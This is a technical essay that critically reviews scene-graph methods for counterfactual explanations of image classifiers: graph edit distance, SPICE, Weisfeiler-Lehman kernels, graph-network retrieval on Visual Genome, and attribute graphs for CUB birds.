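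Approximating the distance is also hard. According to Bülte, Mayer and Müller (2026), in *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem*, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the true distance unless there is also a fast way to decide whether two graphs are identical apart from the numbering of their nodes. Identical graphs have distance 0, and any multiple of 0 is 0, so an algorithm with this guarantee would always identify them.

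These results describe the worst case, and exact programs have improved a great deal in practice. In 2015, Bougleux and colleagues wrote that exact search was limited to graphs of about 10 nodes. Bülte and colleagues report that tree searches now solve benchmark graphs with around 50 nodes in reasonable time, and that integer programming, which encodes the matching as 0-or-1 variables, has solved some with up to 100. Images in *Visual Genome* have about 35 objects each, so computing an exact distance for one pair of photographs may well be feasible, but searching a large collection still requires a great many such distances.

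Bülte and colleagues also improve the theoretical guarantee. Their algorithm applies when removing a few nodes splits one of the graphs into two parts of similar size, and it then splits the parts again. Its running time grows roughly like 4ⁿ for n nodes, compared with n! under the earlier guarantee. For 35 nodes that is about 10²¹ instead of 10⁴⁰, but still far too slow if the worst case occurs.

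### The assignment approximation

Most practical programs therefore look for a good matching, not necessarily the best one. The standard method, by Riesen and Bunke, fills in a table of edit distances between all possible pairs of objects, taking into account the edges attached to each object. It then finds the assignment with the smallest total, much like the outer round of matching for sets of sets.

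*An interdisciplinary survey of network similarity methods* (2019) explains why the table should include edges. If it contained only the cost of changing one object's label into the other's, the assignment would ignore the relations altogether. So each entry also includes the cheapest way of turning the edges at one object into the edges at the other. For the helmet scenes, with unit costs and with incoming and outgoing edges kept apart, the table is:

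| Worn (rows), hanging (columns) | man | bike | helmet | delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| bike | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| helmet | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| insert | 2 | 3 | 2 | |

The entry for man and man is 1 because the man loses his "wearing" edge. The entry for helmet and helmet is 2 because the helmet loses an incoming "wearing" edge and gains an outgoing "on" edge. The entry for man and bike is 5 because one label changes, two edges are deleted and two are inserted. The program's own version of the table has a separate column for deleting each object in the first graph and a separate row for inserting each object in the second, so graphs with n and m objects give a table with n + m rows and n + m columns.

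The lowest-cost assignment pairs each object with the object of the same name in the other scene, for a total of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. This is twice the edit distance because it counts each changed edge at both ends. The program therefore takes only the matching from the assignment, works out the edge edits it requires, and adds up their costs, which here gives the correct distance of 2.

The method fails on the basket scenes. The basket is on bike 1 in picture A and on bike 2 in picture B. Each of these bikes has one rider and one basket, so pairing them has a cost of 0. The two bikes without a basket also match perfectly, as do the two men with a helmet and the two without. This is the only assignment with a total cost of 0. But it is the third row of the table of pairings, in which the men swap bikes, and its edit path has a cost of 4. The program therefore reports twice the true distance, and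 its explanation includes two unnecessary changes of bike.

The result is an upper bound on the edit distance. It is the cost of a real edit path, but not necessarily the lowest-cost one, so it can be too high but never too low. The method gives up exactness for speed. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, according to *Learning Graph Edit Distance by Graph Neural Networks* (2020). *Computing Optimal Assignments in Linear Time for Approximate Graph Matching* (2019) reports that the approximation was good enough for many real problems in Riesen and Bunke's experiments.

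The error in the basket scenes arises because the table assigns a cost to each pairing separately, which leaves out the "riding" edges that two pairings break together. Bougleux and colleagues therefore add a cost for every two pairings made together, so the total equals the true cost of the edit path. Finding the best matching under this total is again NP-hard, so their program only approximates it. In their experiments, it generally came closer to the true distance than the simpler method and took longer, but the running time was still practical.

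These errors matter for the Athens group's results. In *Structure Your Data*, Dimitriou and colleagues compute their reference distances with a faster assignment method that they call suboptimal. In their comparative study, they use similar techniques and call the nearest graph in another class the "gold" counterfactual. That graph is nearest only by estimated distance, which may be exact for one pair and double the true distance for another. If a third picture were at a true distance of 3 from picture A and the method estimated it correctly, that picture would rank ahead of picture B, whose true distance is 2. The risk is probably greatest in photographs with several people, cars or windows, where many objects have the same label and similar edges.

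### Counting shared facts

Some programs compare scene graphs without matching objects. The best-known example is *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016), which scores computer-written captions for images. It converts a caption and human captions for the same image into scene graphs, then compares the facts in them. A fact is an object, an object with an attribute, or a triple. SPICE does not use the image itself.

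Precision P is the share of the caption's facts that also occur in the human captions, and recall R is the share of the human captions' facts that occur in the caption. The score is their F-score, a kind of average that is high only if both are high:

F = 2PR / (P + R).

The same calculation works for the graphs of two photographs. Each helmet scene has three objects and two triples, which make five facts. The scenes share the man, the bike, the helmet and (man, riding, bike), so P = R = 4/5 and F = 0.8. The two facts they do not share, (man, wearing, helmet) and (helmet, on, bike), match the two changes in the edit path, so for this pair comparing facts gives the full explanation with much less effort.

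For the basket scenes F is 1.0, although their edit distance is 2. Both pictures contain a man wearing a helmet, a man riding a bike and a bike with a basket. Keeping duplicates would not distinguish the scenes, because both also have two men, two bikes and two "riding" triples. The comparison fails because the triples don't record whether the bike in (man, riding, bike) is the same as the bike in (bike, has, basket).

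A result by Limmer and Kriege makes the difference from edit distance precise. Under one of their cost functions, inserting and deleting objects is free, changing an object's label is forbidden, and inserting or deleting an edge costs 1. The edit distance is then

|E₁| + |E₂| − 2s,

where s is the largest number of edges that the two graphs can share under a single matching of their nodes. In the basket scenes, each graph has four edges and s is 3, so the distance is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. Edit distance with these costs therefore also counts shared facts, but every fact about a bike has to refer to the same bike throughout. SPICE drops this requirement and counts all four edges as shared.

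A list of facts records even less than sets of sets do. Suppose one picture shows a man riding a bike and wearing a helmet, and a second man with neither. Another picture shows one man riding a bike and a second man wearing a helmet. Sets of sets distinguish the pictures because only the first contains the set {Man, riding Bike, wearing Helmet}. The lists of facts are identical, so F is 1.0.

SPICE also merges all objects of one class and records their number as an attribute, which Anderson and colleagues chose so that a wrong number would count as one error. As a result, three dogs are as far from four dogs as from ten, because {dog, three dogs} shares half its facts with {dog, four dogs} and half with {dog, ten dogs}. The edit distance would be one added node in the first case and seven in the second.

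SPICE treats similarity between concepts just as coarsely. It accepts synonyms from WordNet, but it counts replacing a cat with a dog as just as wrong as replacing it with an ant. A triple with one wrong element gets no credit, because Anderson and colleagues argue that common relations such as "in" and "on" deserve none when they link the wrong objects. Changing (cat, on, sofa) to (dog, on, sofa) therefore leaves only one of the three facts matching and lowers F to 1/3, although the edit path is a single substitution.

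Anderson and colleagues originally tested SPICE on captions. They scored the 15 entries of a 2015 captioning competition, together with human captions, and compared the scores with human judgements of quality. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr, two metrics that mainly compare words and phrases. SPICE was also the only metric that ranked the human captions first. For individual captions, its rank correlation with human judgements was only slightly higher than the others, at 0.45 compared with 0.42 for METEOR and 0.44 for CIDEr. The rank correlation between human judges was 0.73.

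This success is weak evidence for the value of relations. On relations alone, the human captions and two of the systems had the same F-score, 0.023. Objects and attributes separated people from machines much better, especially numbers, where the human captions scored 0.095 and the best system 0.033. The overall correlation probably comes more from objects and attributes than from relations.

SPICE also depends on the program that turns sentences into graphs. *Video Description* (2018), a survey, notes that in the phrase "white dog swimming through river", the program might mistake "swimming" for an object and "dog" for an attribute. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still presents SPICE as a way to evaluate descriptions of traffic scenes, and repeats Anderson and colleagues' caveat that the score does not measure a caption's fluency.

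### Relabelling nodes by their surroundings

Weisfeiler-Lehman relabelling recovers some of the lost connections and is still fast. It first labels each node with its concept. In each round, all nodes simultaneously get new labels, each combining the node's current label with a list of its edges. The list gives each edge's relation, its direction and the current label of the node at the other end. After each round, the program counts how often each label occurs in each graph, and any difference in the counts shows that the graphs differ.

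In the basket scenes, the process goes as follows:

| Round | Picture A | Picture B | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | two men, two bikes, helmet, basket | two men, two bikes, helmet, basket | same |
| 1 | one man with a helmet, one without; one bike with a basket, one without | one man with a helmet, one without; one bike with a basket, one without | same |
| 2 | the man with the helmet rides the bike with the basket | the man with the helmet rides the bike without the basket | different |

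After the first round, the labels contain roughly what the sets of sets contain, plus the incoming edges. The second round passes the information about the basket on to the rider, which separates the pictures without a search for the best matching.

A graph kernel turns such counts into a measure of similarity. For each label in each round, the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel multiplies the number of times it occurs in one graph by the number of times it occurs in the other, then adds up the products. For the basket scenes, the starting labels give 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 1 + 1 = 10. The first round gives 6, since each of the six new labels occurs once in each picture. The second round gives 2, because only the helmet and the basket have the same labels in both. The sum is 18. Comparing either picture with itself gives 10 + 6 + 6 = 22, so the similarity is 18/22, or about 0.82, on a scale where identical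 graphs score 1.

The kernel treats Cat and Dog as unrelated labels unless somebody adds information about related concepts. Its basic form also ignores the names of relations, so it does not distinguish a helmet in a man's hand from one on his head. Different graphs can also have equal counts. The earlier circle of six people and the two circles of three have equal counts in every round and therefore score 1, although their edit distance is 4.

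Dimitriou and colleagues include this kernel and four others in their comparative study as substitutes for edit distance that take less computation. But a kernel yields only a number, so after using it to find the most similar graph in another class, a program still has to compute an edit path to that graph to produce an explanation.

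## Everyday photographs: finding the nearest graph among hundreds

An edit distance or a kernel compares only two graphs at a time, so explaining the class of one photograph in a collection of 500 can take 499 comparisons. In *Structure Your Data*, Dimitriou and colleagues train a neural network to replace most of these comparisons and test it on photographs from *Visual Genome*. Dimitriou had proposed the approach in a diploma thesis, *Scene Graph Retrieval for Counterfactual Explanations Using Graph Neural Networks* (2022).

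### From a collection of graphs to one edit path

The program starts with a scene graph and a predicted class for every image. It randomly samples pairs of graphs and computes each pair's edit distance, using a fast version of the assignment approximation and edit costs from WordNet. For 500 images, it samples 70,000 pairs, or 56% of the total. It then trains a graph neural network on these distances. The network computes a vector for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours.

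The aim is to turn each whole graph into a single vector, called its embedding, so that graphs with a small edit distance have embeddings that lie close together. Every node starts with a word vector from GloVe, a collection that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "man" and "person" start close to each other. The network then combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours and averages the results over the graph. For the variant that performed best, a graph convolutional network (GCN), Dimitriou and colleagues give the formula

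h_G = (1/n) Σᵢ ( uᵢ^(K−1) + Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} uⱼ^(K−1) ).

Here h_G is the embedding of graph G, n is its number of nodes, N(i) is the set of neighbours of node i, K is the number of layers, and uᵢ^(K−1) is the vector of node i before the last layer. The formula leaves out the network's learned weights.

For training, two identical copies of the network each process one graph of a pair. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

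L = E( ‖h_x − h_y‖² − GED(G_x, G_y) ),

where E is the average over the training pairs and GED is the graph edit distance. This cannot be quite what the program minimises. The edit distances are fixed numbers, so the loss as printed is smallest when all graphs have the same embedding. Presumably the difference inside the brackets should be squared. That would fit multidimensional scaling, the technique that Dimitriou and colleagues name as their model, which places points so that the distances between them match a given table. With the square, the loss is smallest when the squared distance between two embeddings equals the edit distance between the graphs.

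After training, the program computes the embeddings of all 500 graphs. To explain the class of one photograph, it ranks the others by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to that photograph's, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It selects the highest-ranked photograph with a different predicted class, then computes one edit path from the first photograph's graph to the second's as the explanation.

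Training and search therefore measure closeness differently. If two embeddings point in the same direction but one is twice as long, their cosine similarity is at its maximum, even though training may have moved them apart because their graphs differ a lot.

### Two subsets and a classifier of places

Dimitriou and colleagues selected two subsets of 500 graphs. For the dense subset, they favoured graphs with many relations and few isolated objects, and they chose the other subset at random.

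| Average per graph | Dense subset | Random subset |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 7.25 | 14.57 |
| Relations | 9.04 | 8.77 |
| Objects without any relation | 0.47 | 3.37 |

Both subsets contain unusually small graphs. An average image in *Visual Genome* has 35 objects, but the largest graph in the random subset has only 20, so the researchers must have limited the size before sampling or trimmed the graphs. Small graphs make the search easier and would also have let the researchers check the reference distances. Two graphs with seven objects each have 130,922 possible matchings, few enough for a program to try them all. But Dimitriou and colleagues use approximate distances throughout and report no comparison with exact ones.

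The photographs have no class labels, so the labels come from the classifier being explained. It is a ResNet50, a widely used image network, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place. Dimitriou and colleagues chose it over a classifier trained on ImageNet because most *Visual Genome* photographs show whole scenes, and only about 3% of ImageNet's classes are scenes. The counterfactual image can come from any class except the starting photograph's.

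A place classifier is not an obvious choice for testing relations, since it may well label a photograph "beach" whether a man is riding a surfboard or carrying it. The experiment also uses the classifier's output only to exclude images of the same class from the search. All the scores below compare graphs with graphs, so none measures whether the predicted class depended on anything in the edit path.

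### A small gap between graphs and concepts

The baseline is the set-based method of Dervakos and colleagues, using concepts without relations. The main score, precision at 1, is the share of photographs for which a method's first choice is the nearest image in another class by the reference edit distance. The researchers also counted the edits needed to reach the retrieved image.

| | Dense: concepts | Dense: graphs | Random: concepts | Random: graphs |
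|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Node edits | 4.91 | 4.95 | 12.15 | 12.18 |
| Edge edits | 7.29 | 7.15 | 7.52 | 7.54 |
| Total edits | 12.20 | 12.11 | 19.67 | 19.72 |
| Edit distance where the methods disagree | 128.67 | 122.41 | 186.77 | 180.67 |

Picking one of 499 images at random would find the nearest one about 0.2% of the time, so both methods are good at finding similar scenes, and about equally good. On the random subset, the graph method's lead in precision is about five photographs out of 500. The graph method needs 0.09 fewer edits than the other method on the dense subset and 0.05 more on the random one.

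The gap is small partly because the two methods usually retrieve the same image, for 75% of the photographs in the dense subset and 73% in the random one. Where they disagree, the graph method's images are closer in edit distance, by an average of 5% on the dense subset and 3% on the random one. Dimitriou and colleagues take this as evidence that their method is superior. But the gain is only about 6 units in each subset, which is less than one edit, since an average edit adds 9 or 10 units because routes through WordNet can be long. In the same cases, the graph method's images require fewer edits on the dense subset (12.03 instead of 12.38) but more on the random one (19.89 instead of 19.44). The researchers give no measure of uncertainty for any of these averages.

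Individual examples support graphs more strongly. For a photograph of a surfer riding a board, the graph method finds a man on a board, while the set-based method finds a man holding one. For a photograph of food with several toppings, the graph method finds a pizza and the set-based method finds a bun with meat. Dimitriou and colleagues also show a photograph from the random subset for which shared concepts mattered more than shared structure. They write that when the starting graph has few relations, a method does better by matching more of the objects.

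Judging by the numbers, relations seem to have made little difference to which photograph a program retrieved. How sets of sets with relations would have done is unknown, but they probably would not have done much worse than the graphs, because concepts alone matched the graphs on precision.

On the dense subset, the two methods choose the same photograph 75% of the time, but each agrees with the reference edit distance only 25% of the time. Surprisingly, then, the network's first choices are much closer to those of a program that compares concepts than to those of the edit distance the researchers trained it on. This is probably because of how the network computes its embeddings.

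### What the embedding leaves out

According to the appendix, all the reported results come from networks with a single layer, so K = 1 and the vectors in the formula are simply the word vectors of the objects. Each object's vector then enters the sum once for the object itself and once for every neighbour it has. If dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i, the formula becomes

h_G = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) uᵢ.

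The embedding is thus a weighted sum of the objects' names, with more weight on objects that have more links. Dimitriou and colleagues describe word vectors for the nodes but mention no features for the edges, so changing a relation from "riding" to "repairing" would not change the embedding.

Applying the formula to the scenes from earlier sections gives the following embeddings, where each word stands for its word vector and links count in both directions:

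| Pair of scenes | Embedding of one scene | Embedding of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Helmet worn; helmet hanging on the bike | (3 man + 2 bike + 2 helmet) / 3 | (2 man + 3 bike + 2 helmet) / 3 |
| Basket on the bike of the man with the helmet; basket on the other bike | (5 man + 5 bike + 2 helmet + 2 basket) / 6 | (5 man + 5 bike + 2 helmet + 2 basket) / 6 |
| One rider; ten riders | man + bike | man + bike |
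| Dog chasing child; child chasing dog | dog + child | dog + child |

The two helmet scenes have different embeddings because the man has two links in one and the bike has two in the other. The other three pairs have identical embeddings. If the program passed information along a relation only from subject to object, the two scenes with the dog and the child would have different embeddings, but the rider pair and the basket pair would still have identical ones.

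The learned weights do not help tell the two basket scenes apart. Every object in one scene has a counterpart in the other with the same name and neighbours with the same names, so a single layer that adds up neighbours computes the same set of node vectors for both scenes, whatever its weights. A second layer could separate the scenes, as the second round of Weisfeiler-Lehman relabelling does.

The program may differ from the printed formula. The usual GCN layer also scales each neighbour's contribution according to how many links the two nodes have. If the program does this and information flows both ways along a relation, the two "riding" links have a total weight of 0.83 in one basket scene and 0.82 in the other, so the embeddings differ slightly. The working system may therefore be able to distinguish these scenes.

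Using the usual version or adding layers makes no difference for the riders, because ten separate copies of the same rider and bike have the same average as one copy. But Dimitriou and colleagues use this difference, between one rider and tens of cyclists, to introduce the case for graphs. Their final edit path would list all the additional riders, but it is computed only after the network has chosen the photograph.

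Real photographs usually differ in other objects too, so exact ties are probably rare. A crowd of riders in front of a tree would have a slightly different embedding from a single rider in front of a tree, because the tree makes up a smaller share of the objects in the crowd scene. Relation names still do not affect the choice. The success with the surfer does not show that the network used "riding". In the photograph retrieved by the set-based method, a cord is linked to both the man and the board. This gives "cord" extra weight in the embedding, which may have been enough to lower that photograph's rank.

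### Edit distance as both target and yardstick

The researchers trained the network to reproduce an edit distance, then judged it by how well it reproduced that same distance. The edit counts in the results also depend on this distance, because they come from the edit paths it produces.

Dimitriou and colleagues defend the choice of edit distance by pointing out that it covers objects as well as relations, always gives the same answer for the same graphs, and applies equally to pixel-based and concept-based methods. They add that the research community already accepts it. These are good reasons to use it to compare scenes, but not to treat a shorter edit path as a better explanation of a classifier's decision.

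Using the same measure to train the network and evaluate both methods should favour the network, since the set-based method was not trained on the reference distances. But the set-based method also had an advantage, because the reference takes its edit costs from WordNet, as Dervakos and colleagues proposed. Both methods therefore share part of the reference's definition of similarity, and a comparison with an independent measure, such as people's judgements of which scenes are alike, could give a different result.

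The training sample also contains many of the answers. The network searches the same 500 graphs that supplied its training pairs, and the researchers chose those pairs at random. So for about 56% of the photographs, the distance to the nearest image in another class is already among the 70,000 computed distances. A program that looked up each photograph's smallest computed distance to another class, without using a network, would therefore find the nearest image about 56% of the time. The network finds it 25% of the time on the dense subset and 21% on the random one.

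The network also saves little time at this scale. Computing the edit distances for all pairs took 13,982 seconds for the dense subset and 18,787 for the random one, or about four and five hours. Training took 12,059 and 16,271 seconds, which is 14% and 13% less. If the training times leave out the 70,000 reference distances, the whole procedure took longer than the calculation it was meant to replace. After training, embedding the graphs and retrieving an image takes only about a tenth of a second.

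The approach could be useful for a much larger collection, where the sample would cover a small fraction of the pairs, or for new photographs whose distances nobody has computed. Dimitriou and colleagues varied the sample from 16% to 80% of the pairs and found no significant gain beyond about half, but they did not test the network on graphs outside the collection. They repeated the experiment on GQA, a question-answering collection based on *Visual Genome*, where precision at 1 was 0.19. GQA contains the same kind of photographs, and the network again trained on more than half of the pairs.

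Computing the edit distance for the existing network's top four images and keeping the one with the smallest distance would improve the results. The nearest image is among those four for 49% of the photographs in the dense subset and 42% in the random one, so precision at 1 would rise to those values. At the measured speed, the three additional distances would take less than half a second per photograph.

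### Networks, kernels and autoencoders compared

In *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations*, Dimitriou and colleagues ask whether methods that need less computation could replace the trained network. They compare three families of methods on the same two subsets, with slightly improved class labels.

The supervised networks learn from 70,000 edit distances, as before. They include the GCN, a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors before transforming the sum. The graph kernels need no training. They include the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel and one that compares the shortest paths between labelled nodes. Autoencoders compress a graph into vectors and learn by trying to reconstruct the graph from them, so they need no edit distances. The best autoencoder for the dense subset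 was ARVGA, whose training includes a second network that pushes the vectors towards a regular distribution.

| Method | Precision at 1, dense | Precision at 1, random | Mean edit distance, dense | Mean edit distance, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised GCN | 0.248 | 0.200 | 105.2 | 159.4 |
| Supervised GAT | 0.164 | 0.176 | 108.6 | 159.3 |
| Supervised GIN | 0.158 | 0.144 | 116.2 | 173.7 |
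| Shortest-path kernel | 0.122 | 0.064 | 129.3 | 208.1 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel | 0.076 | 0.096 | 130.1 | 192.8 |
| ARVGA autoencoder with GIN layers | 0.106 | 0.084 | 128.9 | 198.7 |
| Random-walk kernel | 0.000 | 0.000 | 217.7 | 385.7 |

The supervised GCN finds the nearest image about twice as often as the best kernel or autoencoder, but it takes about three hours to train, compared with less than two minutes for an autoencoder. On the random subset, the GAT finds the nearest image less often than the GCN, but its choices are just as close on average, so missing the nearest image more often does not necessarily mean choosing images that are farther away overall. The tables omit the mean edit distance of the reference images, which would show how far the best network is from the optimum.

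The models rank differently when edits are counted rather than weighted. On the random subset, a plain autoencoder with GAT layers needs the fewest edits, 23.4 compared with 24.2 for the GCN, but its mean edit distance is higher, at 197.6 compared with 159.4. It reaches another class in fewer edits by replacing objects with less closely related ones.

The set-based method, with a precision at 1 of 0.25 and 0.20 in *Structure Your Data*, would be level with the GCN in this table. It would be well ahead of the kernels and autoencoders even though, unlike them, it does not use the links between objects. The comparison is rough because the class labels changed slightly between the studies. A plausible reason for the result is that the kernels treat a cat and a dog as unrelated labels, and the autoencoders are not trained on distances from WordNet. For reproducing this edit distance, knowing which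 concepts are related seems more useful than knowing which objects are linked.

One example in the comparative study fits this explanation. The starting photograph contains a dog and a teddy bear with a bow. The supervised network retrieves a picture of a dog with another toy. The autoencoder retrieves a picture of a teddy bear with a bow but no dog. The kernel retrieves a picture of a train because both graphs have the same star shape, with one object linked to all the others.

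In a simpler case, all the methods agree. To get from a kitchen to an office, they keep the table, the cup and the phone, and replace kitchen items such as a cake with office items such as a laptop. This explanation would make sense from the objects alone.

Some results also differ more between the two papers than between the methods being compared. With a GCN on the dense subset, *Structure Your Data* reports 7.15 edge edits per explanation and the comparative study reports 10.31, while the node edits are almost identical. The improved labels may account for some of this, but a different way of counting edge edits seems more likely. For GIN on the random subset, precision at 1 rose from 0.03 to 0.144. Given changes this large, the earlier paper's gap of 0.09 edits between graphs and concepts is weak evidence of a real difference.

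The graphs contain no information about colour, contrast or brightness, so differences in these between photographs could not have misled the search. Dimitriou and colleagues nevertheless count the absence of such errors in favour of their methods, and suggest that it brings graph-based models close to human perception.

### Three levels of detail in one system

Two years later, *U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) combined the group's representations in a single system. Users can choose plain concepts, sets of sets that include relations, or full graphs, depending on the available data and computing time. The system handles full graphs in two modes. The more precise one uses supervised networks and works on the collection that supplied the training pairs. The other uses autoencoders, scales better and can also handle new graphs.

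The researchers include all three levels in one system and test it on bird photographs and *Visual Genome*. This lets them compare graphs with sets of sets that keep their relations, a comparison that was missing in 2024. They describe the result as a trade-off between speed and expressive detail. They also call the graphs "more faithful", but this means faithful to the scene, not to what the classifier used.

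*U-CECE* also checks edit distance itself, which serves as the reference. The researchers asked people and large vision-language models to compare the counterfactual images retrieved by their graph models with the nearest images by edit distance. Dimitriou and colleagues report that the retrieved images were equivalent in meaning and often preferred. Dimitriou's 2022 thesis had already included an example in which the network's top three results were better than those of the reference.

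If people often prefer the network's choice, a low precision at 1 is less of a problem than it seems, because those choices are scored as errors. But then the nearest graph is no longer a gold standard, and the slightly lower edit distances in *Structure Your Data* are weaker evidence that graphs give better explanations than concepts.

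## Bird species: attributes attached to body parts

Object names alone are very useful for finding similar photographs of everyday scenes, but much less useful for telling birds apart. Nearly every bird has wings, a belly and a beak, and two species may differ only in the colour or pattern of one part. A useful description therefore has to record which attribute belongs to which part.

A bird with black wings and a white belly has the same label set as a bird with white wings and a black belly, {bird, wing, belly, black, white}. As with the red car and the white van, the label set does not show which colour belongs to which part.

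### From annotations to a graph

In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe a collection, usually called CUB, of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowd workers marked the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph and answered 28 questions about the bird, mostly about the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part. The possible answers make up 312 yes-or-no attributes, including 15 for belly colour. Wah and colleagues warn that such annotations contain more errors and subjective judgements than species names do.

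CUB has no scene graphs, so Dimitriou and colleagues built some from these annotations for *Structure Your Data*. A central node represents the bird, and "has" edges connect it to its parts. Further edges connect each part to its attributes, with a label for the type of attribute. The bird with black wings and a white belly has the triples

- (bird, has, wing), (wing, colour, black);
- (bird, has, belly), (belly, colour, white).

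In the other bird's graph, "black" and "white" change places.

The experiment used 422 of these graphs, with an average of 28.52 nodes and 27.52 edges. The smallest has 9 nodes and 8 edges, and the largest has 54 nodes and 53 edges. This constant difference of one fits a graph of a single bird, with its parts and attributes branching out from it. A second bird with its own parts would form a separate tree, leaving the graph with two fewer edges than nodes. Caltech's page for the collection also lists only one bounding box (a rectangle around the bird) and one list of attributes per image. Each graph therefore probably leaves out any other birds in the photograph.

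### Labels such as "black wing"

A label set can bind attributes to parts without a graph if each label combines a part with its attribute. The labels are then {black wing, white belly} for one bird and {white wing, black belly} for the other. CUB's annotations already have this form, with attribute names such as "has_breast_color::grey".

For a single bird, compound labels preserve all the information in the graph. Each part occurs only once, so the label "wing colour: black" specifies exactly where the attribute belongs. If the set also has a label for each visible part, a program can rebuild the whole graph from it. Dimitriou and colleagues summarise their explanations using triples, which are compound labels divided into three fields. In their summary, changing the Parakeet Auklet to the Least Auklet, another species of seabird, means deleting (beak, shape, specialized) and adding (beak,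 shape, cone).

Graphs and compound labels also share a problem when every edit counts equally. Turning the first bird into the second by recolouring its wing and belly takes two edits, but renaming the wing as a belly and the belly as a wing also takes two edits and produces the same graph. Similarly, "black wing" can become either "white wing" or "black belly". To get the sensible explanation, a program has to give more weight to changing a part than to changing a colour.

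The main disadvantage of compound labels is the size of the vocabulary. Fifteen parts and fifteen colours need 30 labels if they are kept separate but 225 if they are combined, and each new colour then adds 15 labels instead of one. The program also needs a measure of similarity that places a black wing closer to a grey wing than to a yellow one. WordNet has entries for "wing" and "grey" but is unlikely to have them for most such combinations. A program could calculate similarity from the part and the colour, but each label would then have to store the two separately, which makes it a small graph. These problems are modest for birds, because the parts are fixed and a list of attributes already exists. They would be much greater for street scenes, where almost any object can have almost any attribute.

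Compound labels fail when there are two birds in view:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One bird | black wings, red beak | black wings, yellow beak |
| Other bird | white wings, yellow beak | white wings, red beak |
| Compound labels | black wing, white wing, red beak, yellow beak | black wing, white wing, red beak, yellow beak |

The labels record the colour of each part but not which bird the part belongs to. Giving every combination of part colours its own label would solve this, but 15 parts with 15 possible colours each allow more than 10¹⁷ combinations. Keeping one set of compound labels per bird also works and requires far fewer distinct labels. Picture 1 then becomes {black wing, red beak} and {white wing, yellow beak}. A full graph is necessary only if the explanation depends on relations between the birds, and sets of sets can express some of those too. CUB cannot be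 used to test any of this, because its annotations cover one bird per photograph.

### Swapping regions between photographs

Dimitriou and colleagues also compared their graphs with a white-box method from *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022). This method explains a decision by swapping parts of the image inside the classifier, without searching descriptions.

The first layers of the network turn a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each containing a list of numbers, and the remaining layers compute the class from this grid. The program takes a photograph I and a photograph I′ of another species. It tries replacing each of the 49 cells of I with each of the 49 cells of I′, which makes 2,401 possible swaps, and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the other species. It then repeats the search until the predicted class changes. The altered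 grid is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′),

where f(I) is the grid for I, and P rearranges the cells of the other grid. The vector a has a 1 for every replaced cell and a 0 for every other cell, and ∘ means multiplication cell by cell.

This procedure comes from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019). It could replace a wing with a head, which makes little sense as an explanation. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore added a term that favours swaps between matching body parts, using a second network to judge which cells match. They also let the program choose cells from several photographs of the other species. On CUB, with a VGG-16 classifier, the share of swaps between cells marked with the same body part rose from 8.3% to 35.3%, and the average number of swaps needed fell from 5.5 to 3.9.

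Image regions preserve the binding between attributes and body parts without any labels, since the region that shows a wing also shows its colour. But a highlighted wing does not show whether its colour or its pattern mattered. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore used 77 compound attributes, such as "striped wing", and estimated which one contributed most to the change. The chosen attribute distinguished the two species in the annotations in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% for the regions chosen by the 2019 method.

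The region method shows that its change flips the decision, unlike a search of sets or graphs. But the mixed grid does not come from any real photograph, and its cells are less local than the highlighted regions suggest. In VGG-16, a cell can depend on an area 212 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, so a swapped "wing" cell may also carry information about the rest of the bird or the background.

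### Nearest birds by edit distance

For the comparison, Dimitriou and colleagues used a ResNet50 classifier and set the target class to the species most often confused with the one in the source image. They trained their graph network on 50,000 pairs of bird graphs, 56% of all pairs. The set-based method used concepts without relations, as in the *Visual Genome* tests.

| | Regions | Concept sets | Graphs |
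|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Node edits | 8.43 | 8.07 | 6.16 |
| Edge edits | 4.70 | 3.66 | 4.34 |
| Total edits | 13.13 | 11.73 | 10.5 |
| Mean edit distance | 257.20 | 263.80 | 211.69 |

Precision at 1 again uses as its reference the edit distance that the network learned to predict. Sets and graphs had equal precision on the dense *Visual Genome* subset, but their precision differs greatly on the bird data.

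The region method's low score is expected. Vandenhende and colleagues pick photographs of the other species at random, because their method looks for regions to swap rather than a similar photograph. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, roughly half of them in the test set. If the 422 images include most of the photographs of each species, a random choice would be the nearest one about 2% or 3% of the time. Counting all the differences between two randomly paired photographs is also a poor way to evaluate an explanation that swaps only a few regions.

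The set-based method does try to find similar images, so its score of 0.02 is more informative. One possible reason for the score is binding. Most birds have nearly the same parts, and if parts and colours are separate labels, the set does not record which part has which colour. But Dimitriou and colleagues say only that this baseline relies on concepts, so "black wing" could have been one concept or two. If it was one, the sets already contained the binding, and the gap must have another cause.

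It is also uncertain whether the graph network uses binding. The formula printed for its embeddings gives the same result for both of the birds at the start of this section:

(3 bird + 3 wing + 3 belly + 2 black + 2 white) / 5.

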